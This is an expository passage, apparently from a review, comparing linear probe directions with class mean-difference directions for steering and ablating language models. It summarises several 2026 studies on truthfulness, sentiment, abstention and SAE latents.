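Researchers often reuse a probe's weights for steering, which means shifting activations along a direction to change a model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They compared a range of directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ δ

where Σ_W is the covariance within the classes. A small λ gives a probe that corrects for noise, and as λ grows, the direction approaches the plain mean difference δ. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the strength of each push so that all directions changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

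For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was, in all three models. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But on truthfulness, steering with the best probe's direction had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. The distinction between filters and patterns explains this well. The probe's direction tilts away from δ to avoid noise, so part of any push along it causes changes unrelated to the concept.

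The size of the gap depends on the concept. On sentiment, the best probe's direction steered about as well as the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker also steered models towards answering "I don't know" to trivia questions. On questions that the model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, the probe's direction increased "I don't know" replies by 28 percentage points in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, almost the same as the mean difference (30 and 18). In Llama, the probe's direction increased them by 32 points and the mean difference by 44. All these probes came from the formula above, so trained probes could behave differently.

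Good separation between the classes can still indicate that steering will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality on Llama 2 7B, always steering with the mean difference. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were further apart along that direction. Accuracy along a fixed kind of direction, such as the mean difference, may therefore help predict which concepts a researcher can steer, even though the most accurate direction for a given concept is often not the best one to steer with.

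Some probe directions do steer a model. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), pushing Qwen2 7B in opposite directions along a learned correctness direction produced a difference of 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction. In five other models, the effect specific to the learned direction was similar or smaller, but always at least 4 points. The experiment used partial least squares, whose first component points along the difference between the class averages, so this result may be less of an exception than it seems. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction, including probe weights and the mean difference, and none worked consistently, although its tests were small.

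Experiments that remove a probe's direction have had similarly mixed results. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) studied 25 prompts on which the language model Minerva 7B suppressed the correct answer. Removing the direction of a probe for falsehood restored none of the answers, while removing a direction tied to the false word restored 11. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used a probe that distinguished repeated from non-repeated words in a small model that made harmful predictions about repeated ones. Removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy from 31.7% to 29.0%, while removing control directions left it about the same. If the probe's signal had caused the errors, removing it should have raised accuracy.

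Learned features have the same problem. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a truth probe's direction down into SAE latents and switched off those most closely aligned with it. This changed the model's answers only about a third as often as switching off latents chosen with the help of their activation statistics, which changed them 17.6% of the time. A latent can closely match a probe's direction and still be inactive on most of the relevant inputs.

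Gradients can show how sensitive a network's loss is to the directions a probe finds, without a large intervention. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured what share of the gradient of the next-word loss lies in a probe's subspace. They divided this by the share expected for a random subspace of the same rank, took the logarithm, and subtracted the result for a control task with random labels. In Pythia 1B, the difference was positive in about 90% of measurements across 12 concepts after the first 64 training steps, so the loss was usually more sensitive to the directions found by probes for real concepts than to those found by control probes. But for parts of speech and several other concepts, the difference peaked within the first thousand steps and then declined, even though probe performance generally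 kept rising.
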